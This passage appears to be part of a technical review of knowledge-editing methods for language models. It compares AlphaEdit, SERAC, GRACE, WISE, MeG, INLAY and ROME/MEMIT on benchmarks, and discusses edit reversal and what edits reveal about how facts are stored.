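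They also lowered the projector's cutoff so that it removed more directions. Specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply, as in the two-dimensional case, where protecting both keys left no room to edit. The keys of new subjects share directions with the keys of existing text, so an editor can't protect all the existing keys and still write to the new ones.

Yang and colleagues' method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance. They measure importance as the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, over 1,000 MMLU questions. On Llama-3, this raised specificity from AlphaEdit's 73.3% to 75.7% with no loss of efficacy. When they gave every weight the same importance, specificity was 72.2%, and the average of the three scores was 87.7%, the same as AlphaEdit's.

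That last version uses only a limit on edit size and a record of earlier edits, with no Wikipedia sample or covariance to represent existing keys. It wrote 1,000 facts as well as AlphaEdit did, with nearly as little damage to neighbours. The projector may still contribute a little, because AlphaEdit's specificity at the same $\lambda$ was 75.0%.

These comparisons involve only ten weight updates each and measure the projector's effect only on editing scores, which can look normal even in a ruined model. On broader tests after the same 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit noticeably lowered Llama-3's scores on programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), while FisherEdit did not.

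### The choice of text matters after all

Kwon and colleagues found that the projector had a much larger effect on mathematics. They made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3 8B in one batch, varying only the text used to estimate $C$. The edited model solved 10.9% of GSM8K problems when that text came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when the model generated the text itself. After 5,000 successive edits, the figures were 0.2% and 56.6%.

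In AlphaEdit's formula, the sampled text affects the update only through the projector $P$, so the change of projector determined whether the model could do arithmetic problems. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the projector does nothing, unless the few dozen most heavily used directions matter much more for some abilities than for others. The self-generated text may also have pushed more directions above the cutoff, though Kwon and colleagues don't report how many each projector removed.

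The damage with Wikipedia was also selective. Scores on mathematics and programming collapsed, while scores on MMLU and a test of common-sense pronoun resolution stayed near their original levels. AlphaEdit showed a weaker version of the same pattern on OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1.

So the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues probably measure different things. The projector has little effect on whether neighbouring facts survive a thousand edits but, at least in Qwen3, it strongly affects whether the model can still do mathematics after many thousands.

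### A reproduction, and a strange recovery

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with the released code. After 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were within about two points of the published figures on all three models.

The edited Llama-3 generated worse text than published, scoring 3.4 instead of 32.4 on a measure of how closely text matches reference articles. Part of the cause was a suspected fault in the released text-generation code, which also lowered the scores of unedited models. With a standard generation function, the unedited models scored closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

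They also tried AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked well on two small Llama-3.2 models and on Qwen2.5 3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell by only four points. It failed on Gemma-2 2B, where efficacy was 45.3% on CounterFact and 0.4% on zsRE. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas the editing formula assumes that $Wk$ is added directly. This mismatch is a plausible cause of the failure, though they didn't test it by changing the formula.

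AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is little evidence about editing. Even before any edits, Phi-3 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 46% of cases, and gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability. A working language model should do far better, so the test set-up was probably at fault.

Suresh and Hariharan then extended the series to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy in percent by the CounterFact rule.

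| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

A model that guesses scores about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space fills up at around 5,000 edits, but the recovery makes this doubtful, because another 5,000 edits would not have brought back nearly all of the facts if the first 5,000 had used up GPT-J's free directions. Four models with different key dimensions also fell to almost the same score at the same point. Liu and colleagues, who edited one fact at a time and used a stricter measure, found 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits. A fault in that stage of Suresh and Hariharan's experiment seems more likely than a limit on capacity, and they leave open whether the recovery is an artifact.

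The decline in Llama-3's general abilities is easier to believe because it was gradual and appeared on several tests. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and most of the drop came after about 5,000 edits. Its ability to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones also declined sharply after that point.

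### Why the verdicts differ

The published results for AlphaEdit range from near-perfect to useless, but most of them are compatible once we compare the tests.

| Test | Model | Facts written | Measure | AlphaEdit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | New answer beats the old one | 98.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000, in batches of 100 | New answer beats the old one | 100% |
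| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J | 5,000, one at a time | New answer is the top prediction | 95.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 5,000, one at a time | New answer is the top prediction | 0% |
| Kwon and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 5,000, in succession | GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.2% |

How success is measured matters most, because a ruined model scores about 50% by the CounterFact rule but 0% when the new answer has to be the top prediction. Yang and colleagues didn't report general tests for Qwen2.5, so their 100% on that model is also compatible with the collapse on MMLU that Anand found after the same number of AlphaEdit edits.

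The number of separate updates probably matters more than the number of facts, as Anand's runs with different batch sizes suggested. Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in 20 updates, and Liu and colleagues wrote 5,000 facts in 5,000 updates. Because the projection is imperfect, each update adds a small change in the directions that existing facts use.

Tolerance for long series of edits also depends on the model. GPT-J tolerates them better than Llama-3 or Qwen3, and nobody has established why. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-J kept the edited facts, but its MMLU score was only about 25%, the level of random guessing, so that benchmark can't show whether its general knowledge survived.

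### What AlphaEdit's success says about storage

The protected values are $W$'s outputs for the sampled keys, as in MEMIT's derivation, although Fang and colleagues describe the protected keys and values as the model's existing knowledge. The guarantee that edits preserve these outputs would therefore hold even if $W$ were a random matrix.

The measurements suggest that pretraining did not leave part of the key space empty, where edits could have added many new facts without disturbing existing ones. No direction is completely unused, AlphaEdit's default projector leaves nearly all directions open, and a stricter projector blocks the edits along with the damage they would cause. AlphaEdit therefore mostly writes into directions that ordinary text also uses. It still works for a while because the changes are small and it avoids the keys of its own earlier edits.

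A layer that stores far more associations than it has dimensions would produce these results, so they don't count against the linear-memory account. But they remove one possible argument for it, because AlphaEdit's high scores don't come from finding directions that existing facts leave unused.

The tests better support the linear description of interference. Remembering the right keys helped more than remembering random ones, keys taken from common words caused much more interference, and changing the sampled text changed which abilities survived. All of this follows from how changing a matrix's output for one key affects its outputs for other keys, and would hold for a linear layer that stored no facts.

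Kwon and colleagues' results also raise a problem for calling the layer a store of facts. Edits about people and places destroyed Qwen3's ability to solve mathematics problems but left its general knowledge almost intact. The model evidently uses the output matrix for mathematics and programming too, so protecting existing facts prevents only some of the damage an edit can do.

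## Do editors that keep new facts outside the weights work better?

An editor can keep new facts in a side memory, a store separate from the trained weights. The weights don't change, so everything else the output matrix does is preserved. For each question, the system must check at run time whether a stored fact applies. If none does, the original model answers as before.

### SERAC: a list of edits and a second model

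*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which works without access to the original model's weights. It stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise, a separate small language model answers instead, using the most relevant edit.

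Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier and the second model separately, on example edits that were each paired with questions the edit should affect and questions it should not. The first group included questions about the edit's consequences, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" Because the second model receives the edit as text, it can answer some of the reversed questions that a model gets wrong after a rank-one edit.

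SERAC was tested with ten edits at a time on a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The hard test set included questions about the consequences of an edit, true-or-false questions, and closely related questions that the edit should not affect. On this set, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the affected questions and changed 2.8% of the answers that should have stayed the same. A simple cache, which returned a stored answer whenever the model's internal state was close to a saved one, scored 94.4% on plain rephrasings but only 51.5% on the hard set.

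Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from misjudging whether an edit applied. On the hard affected questions, the second model was right 98.7% of the time when given the correct edit, but the classifier was right only 85.5% of the time. In a fact-checking task, the classifier rejected only 70.6% of the hard distractors, some of which differ from an edit only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000.

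Adding an edit to a list doesn't change the edits already there, so adding edits one at a time gives the same system as adding them in a batch. With MEMIT, the choice between the two made a large difference in Llama-3. But Mitchell and colleagues tested their list-based editor on at most 75 edits, and a longer list gives the classifier more chances to pick the wrong edit.

### GRACE: a codebook at one layer

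*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) placed the store of new facts inside the model. GRACE adds a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key, a value and a radius. To add a fact to a GPT-style model, GRACE runs the prompt and saves the layer's input at the last token as the key. It then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to find a value that makes the model produce the new answer when the value replaces the layer's output at that token.

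For a new prompt whose state at the last token is $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ and sets the layer's output to

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \epsilon_i, \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the original layer. These keys are states entering the layer, not patterns of MLP activations. They also come from the end of the prompt, so they reflect the relation as well as the subject.

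Suppose the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the state $(3, 4)$, and GRACE stores it with a radius of 1 and a value that produces "Paris". Putting a short unrelated sentence before the prompt changes the state to $(3, 4.5)$, which is 0.5 away, so GRACE returns the stored value. A paraphrase gives $(3, 2)$, which is 2 away, so the original layer runs and the model answers "Seattle". The last column shows how strongly a rank-one edit at $(3, 4)$ would act on the same states, ignoring the key covariance.

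| Prompt | State | Distance from the key | GRACE's output | Leak ratio of a rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt after other text | $(3, 4.5)$ | 0.5 | Stored value | 1.08 |
| Paraphrase | $(3, 2)$ | 2 | Original output | 0.68 |
| Unrelated prompt | $(0, 1)$ | 4.2 | Original output | 0.16 |

The rank-one edit applies about two thirds of the change to the paraphrase, which may be enough to produce "Paris", but it also affects the unrelated prompt. GRACE either applies the whole value or does nothing.

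A radius of 2.5 would cover the paraphrase, along with any other prompt inside it. GRACE adjusts the radii as it adds facts. If a new edit falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. For example, an edit about the tower's architect at $(4.6, 4)$ would be 1.6 away from the first key, so both radii would become 0.8.

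Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 successive zsRE edits to a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. Afterward, GRACE had an F1 of 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on the model's original test, compared with 0.72 before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 and 0.56, respectively. GRACE needed only 137 keys, but each key has a single answer, so the 1,000 edits had at most 137 different answers. When every correction was a different sentence, GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits.

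In a longer test, a larger starting radius improved answers to unseen rewordings and kept the codebook smaller, but reduced accuracy on the original test. GRACE also edits each fact in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

### WISE: an edited copy of the output matrix

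GRACE stores each fact separately, which limits it to prompts that look much like the edited one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, instead copied the output matrix $W$ of one MLP layer, in the later part of the network, and trained only the copy $W'$ on the new facts. For each key $k$, the model uses $W'$ if

$$\|(W' - W)k\| > \epsilon$$

and $W$ otherwise. The left side is the size of the change that the stored edits would make to the layer's output. If the two matrices differed by a single rank-one edit, this size would be the absolute leak ratio times the length of the change at the edited key. WISE's router would then be a threshold on the leak ratio. With a threshold of 0.5 on the ratio, the paraphrase in the table would get the edit and the unrelated prompt would not.

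WISE trains the copy by gradient descent, so the difference between the matrices isn't rank-one. A loss term pushes the change in output above one margin for edited prompts and below another for unrelated text. WISE sets $\epsilon$ to the smallest change recorded for an edited prompt. It also divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copy's entries, and merges the results. *HoReN* (2026) describes a successor, REPAIR, which keeps several edited copies but still routes by how much each copy changes the original output.

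Wang and colleagues wrote zsRE facts into Llama-2 7B one after another. The table gives scores in percent after one edit and after 1,000.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 85 → 1 | 80 → 1 | 99 → 0 |
| MEMIT, in batches | 84 → 69 | 81 → 65 | 99 → 62 |
| GRACE | 99 → 93 | 36 → 8 | 100 → 100 |
| WISE | 98 → 77 | 92 → 72 | 100 → 100 |

GRACE has the highest efficacy on the edited prompts but fails on most paraphrases, while WISE has somewhat lower efficacy but generalizes much better. The perfect specificity scores come from zsRE's easy test, which uses unrelated questions.

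The router accounts for part of WISE's losses. Without the extra training term, specificity after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 72%, but efficacy rose from 77% to 84% and generalization from 72% to 79%. After 3,000 edits, a version with several copies averaged 73% across the three scores, and a perfect router would have raised this to 82%. Even then, a quarter of the edits would have failed, probably because they still interfere with one another inside the copies.

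Results from 2026 show the same trade-off in longer series. Liu and colleagues, who had compared batches with series of edits, also ran these editors on 10,000 successive CounterFact facts. GRACE succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts in Llama-3 but generalized poorly. WISE succeeded on 97.2%, 80.0% and 68.9% in three models, from the largest to the smallest. By contrast, in the main test of *HiEdit* (2026), which writes 8,000 facts one at a time, AlphaEdit produced the new answer on only 11.6% of edited prompts in Llama-3 8B.

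These tests mostly check short answers to familiar prompts. GRACE and WISE both did far worse than ROME when Yang and colleagues let an edited Llama-2 write freely. An editor can therefore store a fact safely and still fail if the stored value can't guide a whole answer.

### Generating a neuron for each question

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* introduces MeG, which adds one hidden unit to an MLP layer of the language model. MeG stores the new facts in a second network, which generates different weights for the unit with every question.

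MeG trains the extra unit separately for each new fact, until the model gives the new answer. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images from captions, then learns from the resulting pairs of questions and unit weights to generate the right weights for a question. The diffusion model receives each question as a vector from a text encoder trained to give paraphrases similar vectors.

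Another network controls whether the unit is active. It is trained to assign each edited question to one of ten categories, picked at random for that question. After training, the entropy of its output, which measures uncertainty, is low for the questions it was trained on and higher for others. If the entropy is above a threshold, MeG sets the unit's weights to zero and the model runs as if unedited.

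The table gives scores in percent for 10,000 facts in Llama-3 8B, without teacher forcing.

| Set | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | MEMIT | 75.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 |
| zsRE | PMET | 65.4 | 54.6 | 20.7 |
| zsRE | MeG | 98.9 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 86.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| CounterFact | PMET | 89.3 | 54.3 | 14.2 |
| CounterFact | MeG | 98.5 | 46.1 | 61.0 |

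MEMIT had a lower combined score over all the measures than PMET on both sets, which one would not have expected from Dong and colleagues' smaller tests. MeG beat both by a wide margin, almost entirely because of its higher specificity. Its generalization was less impressive, falling on zsRE from 81.4% with 1,024 facts to 61.3% with 10,000.

When the unit's weights are zero, the answer can't change, so on CounterFact the gate must have let the unit act on at least 39% of the unrelated questions. In a smaller model, Phi-2, with 1,024 zsRE facts, removing the gate lowered specificity from 88.7% to 53.8% and raised generalization from 80.4% to 83.5%. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.3 also lowered specificity, from 92.1% to 81.2%, and raised generalization, from 78.7% to 82.1%.

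Phi-2 also kept its general abilities after 10,000 MeG edits, scoring 57.0% on MMLU both before and after. Its score on GSM8K mathematics rose from 42.8% to 61.2%, and PMET produced almost the same rise. Editing facts should not improve arithmetic, so the GSM8K comparison is probably unreliable.

### Can benchmarks measure the scope decision?

SERAC, GRACE, WISE and MeG all give wrong answers when they misjudge which questions an edit covers. Singh (2026) argues in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that the standard benchmarks can't measure this judgment.

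To test the argument, Singh built an editor called INLAY. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as a row containing a vector for the question and the tokens of the answer. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, INLAY raises the score of each answer token in turn during generation, so that the model outputs the stored answer. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting it removes the edit completely.

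Singh ran INLAY on 1,689 questions from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE. The edits came as clean question–answer pairs, as paragraphs of evidence, or as facts extracted from those paragraphs. For each question, Singh tried every available action: reciting the stored answer, reasoning over the retrieved evidence, and letting the model answer without the store.

A perfect router, which picked an action that worked whenever there was one, scored 78.74%. A fixed rule that recited whenever possible and otherwise reasoned over the evidence also scored 78.74%, so no router could have beaten it. The two tied in all nine combinations of dataset and format. Ignoring the store gave the right answer on 19 questions, but another action also worked on each of them.

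The reason is that every question was about an edited fact, so the model's old answer was wrong by design. Singh had earlier trained a router that gained 15.9 points on two of the MQuAKE combinations. The router had only learned to override a gate that was wrongly rejecting edits, and the fixed rule overrode it too, but Singh had taken the gain as a sign that the router adapted to each question.

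Singh then removed the relevant edit from the store for half the questions, so that ignoring the store became the right choice there. The perfect router now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points, and on 52 questions ignoring the store was the only action that worked. This confirms the mechanism, though deleting entries is a crude substitute for real questions that no edit covers.

The conclusion is too broad to hold for all current benchmarks. CounterFact includes neighbouring subjects, to which the edit should not apply, and Singh reports specificity on them. INLAY scored about 83% there, so it often applied edits where it should not have. SERAC's hard distractors had already tested whether an editor can tell when an edit applies, in 2022. Singh does show that efficacy and paraphrase scores can't measure whether an editor correctly does nothing, so an editor that always applies its edits can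 do well on both.

Questions about other facts about the same subject are a harder test. RippleEdits includes them along with questions about the consequences of each edit, and Singh compared editors on 100 of its edits. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Retrieval" puts the stored fact into the prompt.

| Editor | GPT-J: consequences | GPT-J: other facts | Qwen2.5 7B: consequences | Qwen2.5 7B: other facts |
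|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| Retrieval | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |

INLAY damaged other facts about the subject as badly as ROME did in GPT-J, even though it doesn't change the weights. Its question vectors evidently don't separate "Where is the Space Needle?" from "Who designed the Space Needle?" well enough. Singh added a check on the relation, but in a separate test the check only reduced the rate of wrongly applied edits from 97% to 67%.

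WISE's scores suggest that its router made opposite errors in the two models. In GPT-J, WISE got many consequences of the edits right but lost most other facts, as if the router nearly always chose the edited copy. In Qwen, it behaved almost like the unedited model, as if the router rarely chose the copy. WISE also accumulated its edits, while the other editors started from the original model for each edit, so the comparison isn't exact. Retrieval did best overall in both models, as it did in Ren and colleagues' comparison.

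### ROME and MEMIT in Singh's sequential test

Singh also wrote facts into models one after another. On GPT-2 XL, ROME's retention of earlier edits and its specificity had both fallen to zero by 25 edits, and the same happened on GPT-J. MEMIT kept both at 100% on GPT-J at every checkpoint recorded. Singh had previously described growing damage as a general fault of weight editing, but narrowed the claim to ROME because of this result.

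The contrast is real but probably overstated. In *Rebuilding ROME*, the corrected code still wrote facts reliably into GPT-J after 5,000 edits. In Singh's test, ROME succeeded on only 20% of single CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues reported 100%, so the set-up may have been faulty. MEMIT's stability doesn't carry over to every model. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, its efficacy was 2% after 100 edits written one at a time.

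Singh's results for GRACE need the same caution. GRACE scored 0% on single CounterFact edits in three models, even on the edited prompt. Singh attributes this to a radius that rarely covers paraphrases, but that wouldn't explain the failure on the edited prompt, which should be at distance zero from its own key. The more likely cause is a mismatch between how the software stored the key and how the test generated answers, since GRACE scored 99% on the edited prompt in Wang and colleagues' tests.

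### Sharing weights as the cause of failure

A GRACE codebook is a key–value memory by construction, and it kept 93% of its edits in a test where ROME kept 1%. So the key–value format can't be why a long series of rank-one edits fails. GRACE gives each fact its own vectors, whereas ROME writes every fact into the same matrix, which the model also uses to process all other text.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of sharing weights, because GRACE also has a sharp cutoff and takes its keys from a different token. WISE helps separate these effects because its edits share a matrix, but its router keeps them from affecting most other text. Over 1,000 edits, its specificity stayed at 100% while its efficacy fell from 98% to 77%, as expected if edits that share weights interfere with one another. A cleaner test would write ROME's own updates into a copy of the matrix and use a perfect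 router.

GRACE replaces a layer's output without using what the layer contains, so it would work equally well whether the layer held facts as overlapping key–value pairs or held no facts. These results therefore don't show that pretrained facts are stored in a different format.

Storing associations separately takes so much space that we should expect them to overlap in a model's weights. In GPT-J, a GRACE entry takes 8,193 numbers (4,096 each for the key and the value, and one for the radius). Ten thousand entries would take about 82 million numbers, more than the 67 million in one of GPT-J's output matrices. All six billion of the model's weights would have room for only about 730,000 entries. A model that learns from billions of words almost certainly has to store its associations in shared weights.

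## What do edited models reveal about how facts are really stored?

An edit can change a model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" by modifying a layer that never stored "Seattle", so its success is little evidence of where the old fact was stored. It is more informative to test whether the old fact survives. If the edited matrix was the only place that stored it, destroying the matrix's output for the edited key should destroy the fact too. If the model then answers "Seattle" again, another part of the model can still supply the fact.

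### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to undo 310 single ROME edits using only the edited weights, without the original matrix, the edited fact or the prompt. They split the edited matrix into its singular components (the rank-one maps that add up to it), deleted the strongest few, and compared the model's next token with that of the unedited model. The table gives the percentages from deleting whichever number of components restored the most answers.

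| Model | Original answer restored, one component deleted | Original answer restored, best case | Still gives the edited answer | Gives neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87 | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-J | 32 | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Llama-3 8B | 5 | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The method works because ROME's edits are strong. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), so deleting it removes nearly all of the edit. In Llama-3, the similarity is 0.20, and the edit is spread over several strong components.

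Deleting a component also removes part of the original matrix. Write the edited matrix as $\hat W = W + d\,u^T$, where $d$ is the change at the edited key, and let $q$ be the unit vector along $u$. If the strongest component reads from exactly the direction $q$, deleting it leaves

$$\hat W(I - qq^T) = W(I - qq^T),$$

because $u^T(I - qq^T) = 0$. The edit is gone, but so is everything that $W$ used to return for the direction $q$. If the key covariance $C$ were the identity, $q$ would point along the edited key, and the layer would return zero for the Space Needle. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the layer returned $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the edited key before the edit, and deleting this direction would leave $(0.43, -0.08)$.

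The old answer usually returns even though the layer's old value does not fully return. This suggests that GPT-2 XL can output "Seattle" without much help from this layer. The evidence is only suggestive, because $u$ points along $C^{-1}k_*$, which may differ greatly from $k_*$ in a real layer. If it does, much of the old value could survive the deletion.

Youssef and colleagues also showed that a fact written by editing is stored differently in the weights from a learned one. They trained the rest of the edited layer to name the new object from the edited matrix alone, with a fixed, meaningless input in place of a prompt. The retrained layer named the right object for 99% of new edits in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5. GPT-2 XL's output matrix has only 1,600 singular components, so if it stores many thousands of facts, most of them have to share components, whereas a ROME edit takes up one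 component almost alone.

### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether different edits rely on the same weights. They used 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model, to train a single mask that sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero. The training objective favored masks that made the original object more probable than the new one, removed at most about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they masked only the last of the five edited layers and tested on another batch of 1,000 edits.

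| Editor | Model | Weights removed from the masked layer (%) | Original object beats the new one (%) | Top prediction matches the unedited model's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

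A mask that wasn't trained on a fact can't have stored it, so the original answers must come from weights that the edit left usable. The mask also reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL for ten relations absent from its training, but only 59% in Llama-3.2.

Comparing the two objects overstates the method's success. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the false object on about 22% of CounterFact facts, so a perfect reversal would score about 78%. The mask scored 82%, apparently because it had learned to favour true objects slightly more than the original model did. The last column is better evidence because it counts any departure from the original prediction as a failure.

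Holmov and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on their conclusion that the mask finds the weights that every edit needs. In GPT-2 XL, edits changed the masked weights by only about a tenth as much, on average, as they changed weights across the whole matrix, and only 18% of the masked weights were among those that ROME had changed most. So the mask mostly deletes weights that the edits barely touched. It may work by pushing the layer's output against whatever all the edits have in common. That would explain how a mask on one MEMIT layer could undo changes that MEMIT had spread over five.

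Some of what the edits have in common may come from the editing method, because every ROME edit at a given layer uses the same $C^{-1}$ and the same kind of value search.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how each part of the model changes the score of the new object. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the MLP's contribution was 35 times its normal size (4.55 against 0.13). The attention layers above it then added far more to the new object's score than they normally add to a true object's, while later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. With the mask on, the extra contributions from attention mostly disappeared. They infer that edits work by capturing attention and leave the stored fact intact.

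The chain of events is plausible and is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which restoring GPT-J's original attention weights lowered the probability of the wrong answer. But the mask acts on the edited MLP, and removing a strong signal at its source would reduce every later response to it, so we can't tell from this result whether attention alone would have been enough to reverse the edit.

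In a further test, ROME made new edits with the mask on, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The researchers take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since ROME's formula returns the exact target value only if every entry of the matrix is used.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole singular components removes every edit at once. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse 50 of 100 edits and leave the other 50 alone. Their method uses gates between 0 and 1 that can shrink each entry of the singular vectors in the strongest components. It trains the gates so that the model's answers about the 50 chosen facts match those of a model with those components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last one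 of the subject.

The method requires knowing which facts to reverse, but not the original weights or the other 50 edits. The table shows how often the predicted next token matched the unedited model's on reversed facts, and the edited model's on the facts to be kept.

| Editor | Model | Reversed facts: before → after (%) | Kept edits that still agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21 → 96 | 74 |
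| ROME | Mistral 7B | 31 → 84 | 90 |
| ROME | Llama-3 8B | 28 → 76 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 33 → 84 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3 8B | 26 → 50 | 57 |

The linear account predicts that removing one edit should have little effect on the others, because each edit adds its own term $d_i u_i^T$ to the matrix and most pairs of subjects have keys that barely overlap. Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that edits are stored in separate, sparse sets of entries within the singular vectors.

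A simple baseline weakens the case for that claim. It uses AlphaEdit to write the reference model's answers back over the 50 facts, which needs no assumption about singular vectors. On the ROME-edited GPT-2 XL, it scored 85% on both the reversed and the kept facts. On zsRE, however, only 47% of the kept edits survived, against 77% with the gates. The gates are therefore safer in that setting, but their success doesn't prove that edits are sparse.

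AlphaEdit's changes were the hardest to undo in Llama-3. Even the reference model, with its strong components completely removed, agreed with the original on only 51% of the chosen facts. Spreading a smaller change over several layers leaves less of it in the strongest components, so the low agreement probably reflects the limits of the reversal method rather than a greater loss of the old facts.

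### What the return of an old fact implies

All these methods recover answers that the edited model no longer gives, so the edits masked the old facts without erasing them. Two different storage schemes would allow this.

Under the first scheme, the edited layer never mattered much, and other layers still supply "Seattle" once the stronger "Paris" signal is removed. Under the second, the layer did hold the fact, and the edit added to its matrix without erasing what was there. A lookup table edited this way would return "Paris" at the edited key, and subtracting the change would bring back "Seattle" even if no other copy existed.

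Recovery from an edit therefore can't distinguish between them unless the method also destroys the layer's old value, as deleting a component partly does. A more direct experiment would be to set the layer's output at the end of "Needle" to zero in the unedited model and check whether the model still outputs "Seattle". If it does, the answer could come from a second copy or from later layers compensating. Holmov and colleagues point to earlier work in which later layers increased their contributions when experimenters disabled one layer.

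### How unedited models recall a fact

Studies of unedited models avoid these problems. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes recall in three stages. First, early MLP layers add many attributes to the state at the subject's last token, a stage called enrichment. Information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt. Finally, attention there extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

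To test whether extraction is a real step, the experimenters looked at cases where an attention layer's output had the right attribute as its top word. In the subject's state, which attention was reading, the same attribute had an average rank of about 1,000, so attention did more than copy a finished answer. However, the ranking shows only which words the model would favour if it turned the state directly into a prediction. An attention head reads states through its own matrix, so it can easily find a city that ranks 1,000th. The attribute could also have been near the top in many cases and still have had an average rank of 1,000.

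They then replaced the subject's state with its version from an earlier layer, which simulates stopping enrichment partway. This lowered the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%, which shows that enrichment matters and continues over several layers. For the linear account, this suggests that an MLP's output at "Needle" is one contribution to a broad description of the tower, and that the city becomes the answer only when attention extracts it.

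In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open model, looks up which sport an athlete plays. They found that a few early MLP layers turned the athlete's name into a state from which a linear classifier could read the sport, but they could not explain how the individual neurons did it. The result supports the idea that MLP layers look up facts about names. It does not support the idea that a single output matrix holds each fact, because the lookup used several layers and interactions among many neurons.

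Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubt that the patterns in MLP weights count as knowledge in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They found that the same editing methods could change grammatical choices, such as which determiner goes with a noun. If a successful edit showed that a layer stores facts, these edits would show that it stores grammar as facts. They conclude that the weights hold complex patterns that influence which words a model produces, and that an account of recall must include attention and the structure across layers.

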